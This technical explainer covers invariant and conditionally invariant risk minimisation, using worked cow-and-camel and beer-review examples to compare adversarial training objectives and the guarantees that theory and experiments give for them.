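# Invariant and conditionally invariant risk minimisation: the adversarial formulation and what theory and experiments show about its guarantees

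## Environments, spurious features and three kinds of invariance

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains predictive models on data from several sources so that they rely only on relations that hold in every source. It addresses the common problem of models that predict well on data like their training data but badly once conditions change. Some related methods train two models against each other. One converts each input into an internal representation, and the other, the adversary, is trained to identify the source from that representation. In conditionally invariant methods, the adversary does this only among inputs that share a label.

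### The cow on the beach

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM with a thought experiment. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using labelled photographs in which most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error but misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

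*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial tagging service on photographs of cows. The service tagged a cow on a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was missing from its top five tags for cows by the sea. The paper's error rates come from wildlife cameras at fixed sites in the American Southwest, where a classifier mislabelled 19.06% of images from sites in its training data and 41.04% from new sites. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but a gap remained, so scenery probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

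The network in the thought experiment behaved as its training objective required. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, picks the model with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reduces each picture to two features, body shape and background colour. The best prediction from both features uses the background whenever it provides information about the animal that body shape does not provide. Training on more photographs of the same kind would only reinforce this reliance on the background.

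Ease of learning also favours the background, since a large green texture is simpler to detect than the outline of a cow. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original example in 2019, adds in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that a network can adopt the green-and-beige rule for most pictures and memorise the few that contradict it. It then labels every training picture correctly, including those of cows on beaches, but still mislabels new pictures of cows on beaches.

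Training data may contain evidence that a feature is spurious, but pooling data from different environments hides it. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. Suppose for simplicity that camels stand on sand at the same rates, that every picture shows either grass or sand, that both animals are equally common and that each country supplies the same number of pictures. A picture with grass then shows a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% of the time in the second. In the pooled data the figure is 85%, and nothing shows whether it varies between countries. Standard practice goes further and shuffles the data. The makers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike, which discarded the record of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

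### Environments and the risk outside them

An environment is a labelled source or condition of data collection, such as a country, a camera site or a hospital. Each environment e has its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Not every split of a dataset yields useful environments. Two random halves have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which relations vary between environments, and splitting along an arbitrary variable can create new spurious relations. Lopez-Paz considers the lack of any recipe for choosing environments one of the field's central obstacles.

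A model computes a representation Φ(X), the features it extracts from the input, and a final predictor w turns these into a prediction. The risk R^e of a model is its expected loss in environment e. Its out-of-distribution risk is the largest R^e over a stated set of environments, including ones absent from training. This risk depends heavily on which environments are in the set. The rule "green means cow" is wrong on 20% of pictures in country A and 10% in country B, so its worst error over those two is 20%. If the set also includes a country where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, the worst error is 100%. Arjovsky and colleagues use a very broad set, which they say could include environments in which someone has switched off the Sun.

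A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data through a relation that can change in a new environment. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three ways this relation arises. The label may generate the feature. A hidden common cause may drive both; for example, cheerful people may write more cheerful reviews and also be more likely to call a review helpful. Or the way people select the data may link the two, as when photographers take their pictures of cows in meadows. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, use a narrower definition, under which a spurious factor influences the input and is statistically associated with the label but does not cause it.

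### Three conditions

Write E for the environment as a random variable, and read ⊥ as "is independent of".

Predictive invariance, the condition behind IRM, requires the label to be independent of the environment given the representation, or Y ⊥ E | Φ. In the cow example, two pictures with the same features must be equally likely to show a cow, even if they come from different countries.

Label-conditioned invariance, Φ ⊥ E | Y, means that the representation is independent of the environment given the label. Photographs of cows from country A must then have the same feature distribution as photographs of cows from country B, and likewise for camels.

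Marginal invariance, Φ ⊥ E, does not condition on the label. It requires each country's pictures, cows and camels together, to produce the same distribution of features.

A representation that keeps only the background violates predictive invariance, because a green picture shows a cow with probability 0.8 in country A and 0.9 in country B. It also violates label-conditioned invariance, because 80% of cows stand on grass in A and 90% in B. But it satisfies marginal invariance. Cows and camels are equally common, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, so exactly half the pictures are green in both countries. A method that enforced only marginal invariance would therefore not exclude this representation.

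Marginal invariance can also rule out a good feature. Suppose cows make up half the pictures in one environment and 90% in another. A perfect shape detector violates the condition because it reports "cow" at different rates. A classifier that labelled half the pictures "cow" in both environments would mislabel at least 40% of the pictures in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues use these proportions to warn against marginal matching. They give the best possible accuracy as 20% when it is 60%, but their warning still holds because ordinary training would do better.

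### Features that cause the label and features the label causes

Prediction is causal when it infers a label from its causes and anticausal when it infers a label from its effects. Wang and Veitch give screening for diabetic eye disease as an anticausal example, because the disease damages blood vessels and the damage appears in the photograph of the retina.

The distinction between causal and anticausal prediction matters because researchers commonly assume that the mechanism from cause to effect stays fixed while the frequency of the cause varies. Under this assumption, the probability of the label given the features is stable in causal prediction. In anticausal prediction, the distribution of the features given the label is stable, but the probability of the label given the features changes with the label's frequency. A change in that frequency between environments is called label shift.

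*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, based on beer reviews, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ is the passage about smell, Y is the score for smell, and X₂ is the overall verdict, which the smell score influences. All three take the values 0 and 1. In both environments, Y agrees with X₁ 90% of the time, and X₂ agrees with Y 90% of the time. Only the frequency of X₁ = 1 differs between environments, but by Bayes' rule this also changes the probability of Y given X₂.

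| Quantity | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Condition at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that X₁ = 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | marginal |
| Chance that Y = 1 when X₁ = 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | predictive |
| Chance that X₁ = 1 when Y = 1 | 0.900 | 0.931 | label-conditioned |
| Chance that X₂ = 1 | 0.500 | 0.564 | marginal |
| Chance that Y = 1 when X₂ = 1 | 0.900 | 0.926 | predictive |
| Chance that X₂ = 1 when Y = 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | label-conditioned |

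In environment 1 the cause and the effect predict the label equally well, so ERM does not favour either. Across the two environments, the cause satisfies only predictive invariance and the effect only label-conditioned invariance. Neither condition implies the other in general. If the label distribution is the same in every environment, however, label-conditioned invariance implies both predictive and marginal invariance, because the representation and the label then have the same joint distribution in every environment. Which condition suits a task depends on its causal structure.

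That structure can be hard to determine. The closing dialogue in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper gives two views of how images relate to their labels. In one, a person looks at the pixels of a photograph and writes down "cow", so the pixels cause the label. In the other, which concerns handwritten digits, a writer intends a 7 and produces its pixels, so the label, understood as the intention, causes the pixels.

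Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a numerical label. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on both features gives X₁ and X₂ weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM gives X₂ most of the weight because X₂ predicts Y with less noise, so an environment that fixed X₂ at one million would push the predictions above 900,000.

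Even X₁ does not strictly satisfy Y ⊥ E | X₁ here. The average of Y given X₁ is the same in both environments, but Y varies more around that average where σ² = 20. Under squared error, IRM requires only that this average be the same across environments. Lopez-Paz states that IRM's condition is equivalent to full independence when the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and the final predictor is unrestricted. For a yes-or-no label, the average determines the whole distribution, so the two conditions are equivalent.

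### Measuring dependence, and playing against it

Entropy, H(Y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Y | Φ), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Φ is known. In the pooled cow and camel pictures, knowing the background reduces the uncertainty about the animal from 1 bit to 0.610 bits. This reduction of 0.390 bits is the mutual information between the background and the animal.

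The conditional mutual information I(Y; E | Φ) = H(Y | Φ) − H(Y | Φ, E) measures how much learning the environment reduces uncertainty about the label when Φ is already known. It is zero exactly when predictive invariance holds. When Φ is the background, learning the country lowers the uncertainty from 0.610 to 0.595 bits, a drop of 0.014 before rounding. The background carries about 27 times as much information about the animal as the country adds, and this small addition is the only evidence that the background's relationship to the animal is unstable. The corresponding quantities for label-conditioned and marginal invariance are I(Φ; E | Y) and I(Φ; E).

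In a minimax game, one player picks the option that leaves them best off after the opponent's best reply. If one child cuts a cake and another takes the first piece, the cutter does best to halve it, because the other child would take the larger piece of any uneven cut. In the games that follow from the three conditions, an adversary looks for dependence on the environment, and training adjusts the representation to minimise how much the best adversary could find.

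### From subsets of variables to learned representations

The idea of using invariance in this way came from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) presents invariant causal prediction, a method for finding the direct causes of a variable from data gathered under different conditions. The method tests, for every subset of the observed variables, whether a single regression on that subset fits all environments with the same coefficients and error distribution. It then returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If only {X₁} and {X₁, X₃} pass, it returns X₁.

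If no environment interferes with the label's own mechanism and the tests are run at the 5% level, the probability that all the reported variables are true causes is at least 95%. This guarantee makes the method cautious. Given a single environment, it normally reports nothing, and merging environments can shrink but never enlarge the set of causes that it could identify in principle. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 variables already have more than a million subsets.

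The approach fails earlier for photographs, because the observed variables are pixels and no subset of pixels is "the cow". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore learned a representation instead of choosing a subset, and replaced the statistical test with the requirement that a single predictor on top of the representation be optimal in every training environment. Lopez-Paz now describes the evidence that this works better than ERM as limited.

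### A note on names

"Conditional invariance" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that the label's distribution given the representation is the same across environments, which Wang and Veitch call "sufficiency invariance", or that the representation's distribution given the label is the same, which they call "conditional distribution invariance". From here on, "conditionally invariant" refers only to the second meaning, Φ ⊥ E | Y. The first, Y ⊥ E | Φ, is called predictive invariance, and IRM is grouped with it.

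The abbreviation CIRM can also cause confusion, because Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, use it for "conditional invariant residual matching", not "conditionally invariant risk minimisation". Their method builds a stand-in for the label from features that satisfy a version of label-conditioned invariance, subtracts the part of the inputs that the stand-in explains, and matches the average of the remainder between training and target data. Unlike IRM, it needs unlabelled inputs from the target environment.

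## Games in which the adversary predicts the label

One way to test predictive invariance is to look for a predictor that does better in a single environment than the predictor shared by all environments. If one exists, the label relates to the representation differently in that environment. IRM turns this test into a penalty without using an adversary. Later methods train a second predictor, the adversary, to find the improvement.

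### From IRM to IRMv1

Among the pairs of Φ and w that meet IRM's condition, Arjovsky and colleagues select the one with the lowest total risk:

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w ∈ arg min over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every training environment e.

This is a bilevel problem because each constraint contains an optimisation. To check one candidate Φ, the algorithm has to find the best final predictor in every environment, and do so again whenever Φ changes. With neural networks, this would mean a full round of training for each small adjustment to Φ.

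Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each environment. The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and that environment's own best final predictor, works badly even in their numerical example from the previous section, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let Φ output the pair (X₁, cX₂), where c controls how much of X₂ enters the representation, and let w use only the first entry. In the environment with σ² = 10, the best final predictor puts weight 1/11 on X₁ and 10/(11c) on cX₂, so the squared distance is about 0.83 × (1 + 1/c²). This grows without limit as c approaches zero and drops to zero only when c is exactly zero. An algorithm that follows this slope downward would increase c and move away from the invariant representation.

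A better penalty comes from the normal equations, which any best least-squares predictor satisfies. The squared norm of E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY] measures how badly w violates them. In the same example it equals 100c², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

This penalty has a loophole. Dividing Φ by 100 and multiplying w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w and training only Φ. They show that for linear predictors the fixed w can be the single number 1, in which case Φ outputs the prediction itself. This gives IRMv1:

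min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope shows whether multiplying the predictions in an environment by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss there. In the numerical example, ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the predictor 0.0625X₁ + 0.9375X₂. With squared error, its slope is +0.586 where σ² = 10, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the loss, and −0.586 where σ² = 20, so slightly larger ones would. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so rescaling the predictor would not reduce the pooled loss, but their squares add up to a penalty of 0.687.

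The predictor X₁ has a slope of zero in both environments, but its squared errors sum to 30, against 1.875 for ERM's predictor. IRMv1's objective is therefore lower for X₁ only if λ exceeds about 41. The threshold is this high because the evidence of instability is weak compared with the accuracy lost by using X₁.

### A second predictor that sees the environment

IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling all predictions would improve them. Chang and colleagues instead train a second full predictor of the label, which takes the environment as an extra input.

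Invariant Rationalization, by Chang and colleagues, explains a label by selecting a short passage of the text that is enough to predict it. Earlier methods chose the passage with the most mutual information with the label, but that passage may be only spuriously correlated with the label. Let the representation Z be the text with everything outside the passage masked. Chang and colleagues also maximise the mutual information I(Y; Z), but they require the label Y to be independent of the environment E given Z (Y ⊥ E | Z).

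The constraint holds exactly when H(Y | Z) = H(Y | Z, E). Both entropies can be estimated by training predictors, because the lowest possible cross-entropy loss equals the conditional entropy. The game therefore has three players. A generator g selects the passage Z, a predictor f_i predicts the label from Z, and a predictor f_e predicts it from Z and E. If L_i and L_e are the average losses of the two predictors, the objective is:

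min over g and f_i, max over f_e, of L_i + λh(L_i − L_e).

The adversary, f_e, maximises the objective by predicting the label as accurately as it can, because its loss enters with a minus sign. The generator and f_i are trained to keep L_i low, and the generator must also choose passages for which knowing the environment gives f_e no advantage. If both predictors are optimal, the gap L_i − L_e equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; E | Z).

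The function h must be convex, never decrease, and strictly increase from zero upwards. Chang and colleagues suggest h(t) = t or h(t) = max(t, 0). These agree when both predictors are optimal, because extra information cannot raise the lowest possible loss. They differ when f_e is worse than f_i, which can happen temporarily during training. In that case, h(t) = t rewards the generator for choosing passages on which f_e has a high loss, whereas max(t, 0) does not.

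Training alternates between gradient descent for the minimising players and gradient ascent for the adversary. One round can run as follows:

1. The generator selects a passage from each review in a batch drawn from all environments.
2. The adversary f_e receives the passages and their environments, and takes a step that lowers its prediction loss. This raises the objective.
3. The predictor f_i receives the passages alone and takes a step that lowers its own loss.
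4. With both predictors held fixed, the generator takes a step that lowers L_i + λh(L_i − L_e). This makes it less likely to choose passages that f_e predicts better than f_i does.

The beer example from the previous section shows how large the gap might be. Suppose the two environments supply equal numbers of reviews. If the generator selects the overall verdict, the lowest possible losses are 0.4673 bits for f_i and 0.4656 bits for f_e, a gap of 0.0017. If it selects the passage about smell, both losses are 0.4690 bits. Without the penalty, the generator would select the verdict, which has the lower L_i. With h(t) = t, any λ above 0.99 makes it select the passage about smell instead, provided the predictors are accurate enough for a difference of 0.0017 bits to show.

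Selecting a word is a yes-or-no choice, so gradients cannot pass through it directly. Chang and colleagues offer two ways to handle the selection. The first adds penalties for selecting too much or too little text and for switching often between selected and unselected words. It is flexible but leaves three multipliers to tune. The second scores every position and keeps one passage of fixed length, starting at the position with the highest score. The backward pass then uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to that choice. After training, f_e is no longer needed, and neither the generator nor f_i takes the environment as input, so the model can handle new texts from unknown environments.

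### The regression version

Gu and colleagues built a similar game for regression, the Focused Adversarial Invariance Regularized (FAIR) estimator. In their notation g is the predictor itself, and each environment has its own adversary f⁽ᵉ⁾, which looks for a pattern in the residual Y − g(X), the part of the label that g leaves unexplained. With Eₑ for the average in environment e and ℓ for the loss, the objective is:

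min over g, max over all f⁽ᵉ⁾, of Σₑ Eₑ[ℓ(Y, g(X))] + γ Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − g(X)) f⁽ᵉ⁾(X) − ½ f⁽ᵉ⁾(X)²].

The product (Y − g(X)) f⁽ᵉ⁾(X) is large on average when f⁽ᵉ⁾ correlates with the residual. The squared term stops the adversary from raising its score just by making f⁽ᵉ⁾ larger. Where the average residual is r, the adversary's best output is r, which contributes ½r². The adversary can always output zero, so the penalty is never negative when it plays its best reply.

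The expression in the second pair of square brackets equals ½(Y − g)² − ½(Y − g − f⁽ᵉ⁾)², the reduction in half the squared error from adding an environment-specific correction f⁽ᵉ⁾ to the shared predictor g. FAIR's penalty therefore has the same form as the gap L_i − L_e in Invariant Rationalization, with squared error in place of cross-entropy and h(t) = t. Only the conditional average of Y has to match across environments, as in IRM with squared error.

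Each adversary may use only the variables that g uses. Invariant Rationalization applies the same rule, so f_e does not receive the masked words. The numerical example shows why this is necessary. If g is X₁, an adversary restricted to X₁ cannot reduce the squared error, so the penalty is zero. An adversary that could also use X₂ would reduce the error from 10 to 0.91 in one environment and from 20 to 0.95 in the other, for a penalty of 14.1. ERM's predictor would incur a penalty of only 0.0068 against the same adversary, so the game would penalise g for omitting a spurious feature. Gu and colleagues conclude that without the restriction, their penalty would have the same effect as ordinary least squares.

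The size of γ matters too. With the restriction in place, X₁ has a penalty of zero and ERM's predictor still has a penalty of 0.0068. If ℓ is half the squared error, their risks are 15 and 0.94, so X₁ has a lower FAIR objective than ERM's predictor only if γ exceeds about 2,080. Gu and colleagues use γ = 36 in their linear simulations and recommend a similar value for causal discovery. A value of that size would be far too small here, because X₂ is highly predictive and its relation to Y barely changes between the two environments.

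In Gu and colleagues' comparison, FAIR's test is more detailed than IRMv1's because it requires every coefficient to match across environments, while IRMv1 requires only the sums of the coefficients to match. But this form of FAIR selects from a given list of variables and does not learn a new representation.

The adversary must be able to represent at least the functions available to g, and it can be more flexible. If an analyst knows that the true relationship is linear, they can restrict g to linear functions and use a neural network as the adversary. The network can then expose a spurious variable through a curved pattern in the residual. In some cases this works with only one environment.

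FAIR's penalty targets only the irrelevant variables that bias the predictor, such as background colour. Gu and colleagues consider others, such as the time of day a photograph was taken, nearly harmless, and leave them to standard methods of variable selection.

### Training FAIR with soft gates

The rule about shared variables makes FAIR hard to train. Each variable is either included or excluded, so 70 variables allow about 10²¹ combinations, and training a separate game for each combination is impossible.

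Gu and colleagues place a gate on each variable and apply the same gates to the inputs of g and of every adversary. Gate j is open with probability sig(vⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−vⱼ)), where vⱼ is a number that the algorithm learns. To open or close a gate at random, a program can draw Uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and open the gate if log(Uⱼ/(1 − Uⱼ)) is at most vⱼ. The result jumps between 0 and 1, so it provides no useful gradient. The Gumbel approximation replaces it with a smooth value:

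gate j = 1 / (1 + exp((log(Uⱼ/(1 − Uⱼ)) − vⱼ)/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how close the gate's value is to 0 or 1. If vⱼ = 1 and the random draw is 0.5, the value is 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. Training lowers τ gradually, so the gates begin partly open and end almost fully open or shut. The name refers to the Gumbel distribution, because log(Uⱼ/(1 − Uⱼ)) has the same distribution as the difference between two independent Gumbel random variables.

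In the simulations with linear predictors, each iteration takes one descent step for g and the gates, then three ascent steps for the adversaries. The algorithm runs for 50,000 iterations on batches of 64 examples. Gu and colleagues found the training dynamics highly unstable and the resulting coefficients less precise than those of ordinary regression. They therefore add a final step that fits a new least-squares regression on only the variables whose gates are open with probability above 0.9.

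### Environments as players

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) also turns IRM into a game, but its players are the environments, and none of them tests for invariance. Each environment has its own final predictor wᵉ, but all of them must use the average of these predictors, w_av. Each environment chooses wᵉ to minimise its own risk, Rᵉ(w_av ∘ Φ), given the choices of the others. At a Nash equilibrium, no environment can lower its risk by changing only its own predictor.

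Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged predictors at the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant predictors. They assume that adding two final predictors, or multiplying one by a number, always gives another allowed predictor. Linear functions satisfy this assumption, as do neural networks of arbitrary depth with ReLU activations. Under this assumption, any one environment can turn the average into any allowed predictor by choosing a large enough wᵉ. At an equilibrium, no environment can lower its risk by changing its wᵉ, so the average must already be optimal in every environment. Conversely, if one predictor is optimal in every environment, it is an equilibrium for all of them to choose it.

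In the numerical example, a Φ that outputs only X₂ is not invariant, because the best coefficient is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. Suppose the two coefficients are updated in turn, each to its best reply, which is the value that makes their average equal the best coefficient for that environment. One coefficient then rises by 0.046 in every cycle and the other falls by the same amount, so the coefficients never converge. If Φ outputs X₁, the best average is 1 in both environments, and any two coefficients that add up to 2 form an equilibrium.

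Training again proceeds in turns, with each environment adjusting its predictor to lower its own risk. An equilibrium may not solve IRM, which also requires the lowest total risk among the invariant predictors. For example, if Φ outputs zero for every input, always predicting zero is an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the game can leave the input unchanged and still find every invariant predictor that an invertible Φ would allow, so one version of their method learns no representation.

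### Total variation and adversaries with other tasks

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, relate IRMv1 to total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. Engineers use it to remove noise from images. Lai and Wang treat the final predictor w as varying with the environment, and interpret the IRMv1 penalty as the average squared slope of the risk with respect to w. They propose squaring the average absolute slope instead:

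min over Φ of E_w[R(w ∘ Φ)] + λ(E_w[|∇_w R(w ∘ Φ)|])².

If two environments have slopes of 0 and 1, the average squared slope is 0.5, but the square of the average slope is 0.25. If both slopes are 0.5, both penalties are 0.25. The new penalty is therefore more lenient when the slopes are uneven. Lai and Wang prefer it because the corresponding measure in image processing removes noise while keeping sharp edges, and they expect it to make the risk less sensitive to changes of environment. Their derivation assumes that Φ is already uncorrelated with the environment, which is what training is supposed to achieve, so it doesn't explain why training would produce such a Φ.

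All the objectives so far need an environment label for each training example. Lai and Wang also cover two earlier methods, ZIN and TIVA, that infer missing labels. ZIN uses auxiliary information about each example, such as the date or location of a photograph. An adversary ρ converts this information into weights that divide the example among a fixed number of candidate environments. It chooses the weights that maximise the gradient penalty, while Φ and w are trained to minimise the risk plus that penalty:

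min over Φ and w of R(w ∘ Φ) + λ max over ρ of ‖∇_w R(w ∘ Φ, ρ)‖².

The adversary looks for the grouping that makes the current predictor appear least invariant. TIVA combines the auxiliary information with the ordinary inputs and learns which variables to use for prediction and which for grouping. Both methods limit the adversary by restricting the information it can use to group examples. If it could group them by label, it could make almost any imperfect predictor look unstable.

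Lai and Wang also argue that the penalty strength λ should depend on Φ, but they do not say how to set it. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, give this task to an adversary with parameters Ψ:

min over Φ, max over Ψ, of E_w[R(w ∘ Φ)] + λ(Ψ, Φ)(E_w[|∇_w R(w ∘ Φ)|])².

They call the solution a semi-Nash equilibrium: Ψ is the best reply to the chosen Φ, and Φ is the best choice assuming that Ψ adapts to any change in Φ. The adversary can only multiply a penalty that is never negative, so whenever the penalty is above zero, its best reply is the largest λ that its parameters allow. The limits on those parameters and the length of training therefore largely determine the strength of the penalty. A second version of the objective adds an adversary that infers the environments, as in ZIN.

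Averages can also hide a problem inside an environment. If nearly all the cows in a country stand on grass, the few on beaches hardly affect that country's average loss or its slope. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, add an adversary that gives such examples more weight. A network with parameters θ scores every example, and the method converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 within each environment. The adversary can therefore emphasise the cows on beaches but cannot give one country more weight than another. The objective is:

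min over Φ, max over θ and Ψ, of R_main + λ(Ψ, Φ)P_TV − βKL_env.

R_main is the average of the environments' weighted risks, and P_TV is the average absolute slope of the same weighted risks. Because both use the same weights, examples that count more towards the loss also count more in the test for invariance. KL_env measures how far the weights are from their reference values, which are uniform when the environments are known, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from them.

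If the losses are fixed and the slope term is left out, the adversary's best weights are proportional to e^(loss/β). An example with a loss of 2.1 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1 when β = 1, but only 1.2 times the weight when β = 10. A low β therefore concentrates the weight on the examples with the highest loss, which may include both mislabelled examples and rare but valid ones. When environment labels are missing, another network infers them from auxiliary information. This network is trained only to maximise P_TV, while the reweighting adversary also responds to the prediction loss.

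## Games in which the adversary predicts the environment, with and without the label

An adversary called a discriminator can also test a representation by trying to predict the environment from it. If the environments are equally common and even the best discriminator does no better than chance, the representation satisfies marginal invariance. If the same is true when the discriminator is given only examples that share a label, the representation satisfies label-conditioned invariance.

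### The domain-adversarial network

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues designed this game in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) for two environments, only one of which has labels. For example, a developer may have labelled synthetic images of house numbers and want to read unlabelled real photographs. This problem is called domain adaptation. IRM addresses a different problem, in which every training environment has labels and the test environment is unseen.

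The network splits after the representation Φ. One branch, w, predicts the label, and the other, the discriminator D, predicts the environment. With L_label for the average label loss on the labelled data and L_env for the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, summed over the two environments, the objective is:

min over Φ and w, max over D, of L_label(w ∘ Φ) − λL_env(D ∘ Φ).

As in Invariant Rationalization, the adversary's loss enters with a minus sign, so Φ is trained to raise it while keeping the label loss low. Writing θ for the parameters of each part and μ for the learning rate, one update is:

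- θ_Φ ← θ_Φ − μ(∂L_label/∂θ_Φ − λ ∂L_env/∂θ_Φ)
- θ_w ← θ_w − μ ∂L_label/∂θ_w
- θ_D ← θ_D − μλ ∂L_env/∂θ_D

The minus sign in the first line is the only difference from ordinary training with two prediction tasks. Ganin and colleagues implement it with a gradient reversal layer between Φ and D. The layer leaves its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so standard software can train all three parts together. Without the reversal, training would make the environment easier to identify.

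The design follows a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds the error in the unlabelled environment. The bound is the sum of the error in the labelled environment, a measure of how well a classifier can separate the two environments, the lowest combined error that a single classifier could reach in both, and terms for sample size. The game reduces the first two quantities, but hiding the environment can increase the third.

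### What hiding the environment removes

Suppose two countries supply these pictures:

| Animal | Country A | Country B | Chance that the picture is from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Camel | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Either | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If Φ is a perfect shape detector, the discriminator can predict environment A for every cow and B for every camel with 75% accuracy, so Φ is penalised. If shape is the only information available, Φ can avoid this penalty only by giving cows and camels the same distribution of features, which leaves the label predictor no better than guessing.

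A representation that also detects the country can do better by representing a third of A's cows as camels and a third of B's camels as cows. Each country would then appear to have 50 of each animal, and the label predictor would be right 75% of the time. The penalty thus rewards Φ for using cues that the penalty was meant to remove, such as soil colour. Wang and Veitch warn more generally that enforcing an invariance that does not match the causal structure can increase dependence on spurious factors.

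The outcome can be worse if country B has no labels. Φ could then give A's cows and B's camels one value, and A's camels and B's cows another. The discriminator would do no better than chance, and the label predictor would be right on every picture from A and wrong on every picture from B. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) prove lower bounds on the error of such methods when label frequencies differ.

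Marginal invariance suits some problems. In Wang and Veitch's version of the helpful-review example, the part of the text unaffected by the writer's mood has the same distribution for every type of product, which justifies matching that distribution. For anticausal problems, the same analysis supports label-conditioned invariance instead.

### One discriminator per class

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, train a separate discriminator Dⱼ for each class j, using only examples of that class. All the training environments have labels, and the test environment is unseen. With Dⱼᵐ for the probability that the discriminator assigns to environment m, the value of its game is:

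Vⱼ = Σₘ E[log Dⱼᵐ(Φ(X)) | Y = j, E = m].

Each discriminator is trained to raise its Vⱼ, and Φ is trained to lower it. At the population level, the lowest possible value occurs exactly when class j has the same feature distribution in every environment.

The perfect shape detector now passes, because the cow discriminator receives the value "cow" for every picture and cannot tell the countries apart, however many cows each one has. A background detector still fails, because the cow discriminator can answer "B" for grass and "A" for sand. With 80% of cows on grass in A and 90% in B, as before, it is right 55% of the time when the countries carry equal weight.

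Separate discriminators see few examples of rare classes and can overfit. Li and colleagues therefore add a discriminator that sees all classes at once, with weights that make the classes equally common in each environment. With L classes, an example of class j in environment m gets the weight 1/(L × Pₘ(Y = j)). In the table above, each of A's cows gets a weight of 0.67 and each of A's camels a weight of 2, so both animals count as 50 pictures. With V_norm for the value of this reweighted game, the full objective is:

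min over Φ and w, max over all discriminators, of L_label + λ(Σⱼ Vⱼ + V_norm).

As *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) counts them, this requires two more classifiers than there are classes.

The reweighted discriminator cannot replace the others. In the earlier example, camels stand on grass 20% of the time in A and 10% in B. When the classes have equal weight, this change cancels the change for cows, so only the discriminators for single classes can detect that the background is unstable.

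Li and colleagues tested each part separately on three datasets: handwritten digits rotated by four different angles, photographs from four collections (VLCS), and pictures in four styles, such as photographs and sketches (PACS). They held out each environment in turn. Averaged over the four held-out environments, the accuracies were:

| Penalty added to ordinary training | Rotated digits | VLCS | PACS |
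|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Marginal discriminator | 87.4% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Class discriminators only | 86.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Reweighted discriminator only | 88.1% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Both | 88.2% | 69.6% | 68.9% |

The class discriminators did worse than a marginal one on the digits, where each had only 80 to 160 examples per environment, and better on the two larger image datasets. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, but many of the gaps are about one percentage point, and Li and colleagues report no error bars. On PACS, adding the reweighted discriminator slightly lowered the average.

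*Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) also uses two penalty terms to match each class. As usual, the joint distribution matches only if the label frequencies match too.

### Giving the label to a single discriminator

A single discriminator can replace the separate ones if it receives the label as an input. The simplest way is to append the label to the features. A linear discriminator then has a different threshold for each class but the same weights on the features. This fails in the background example, where grass indicates environment B for cows and environment A for camels. The best shared weight on grass is zero, so the discriminator misses both changes.

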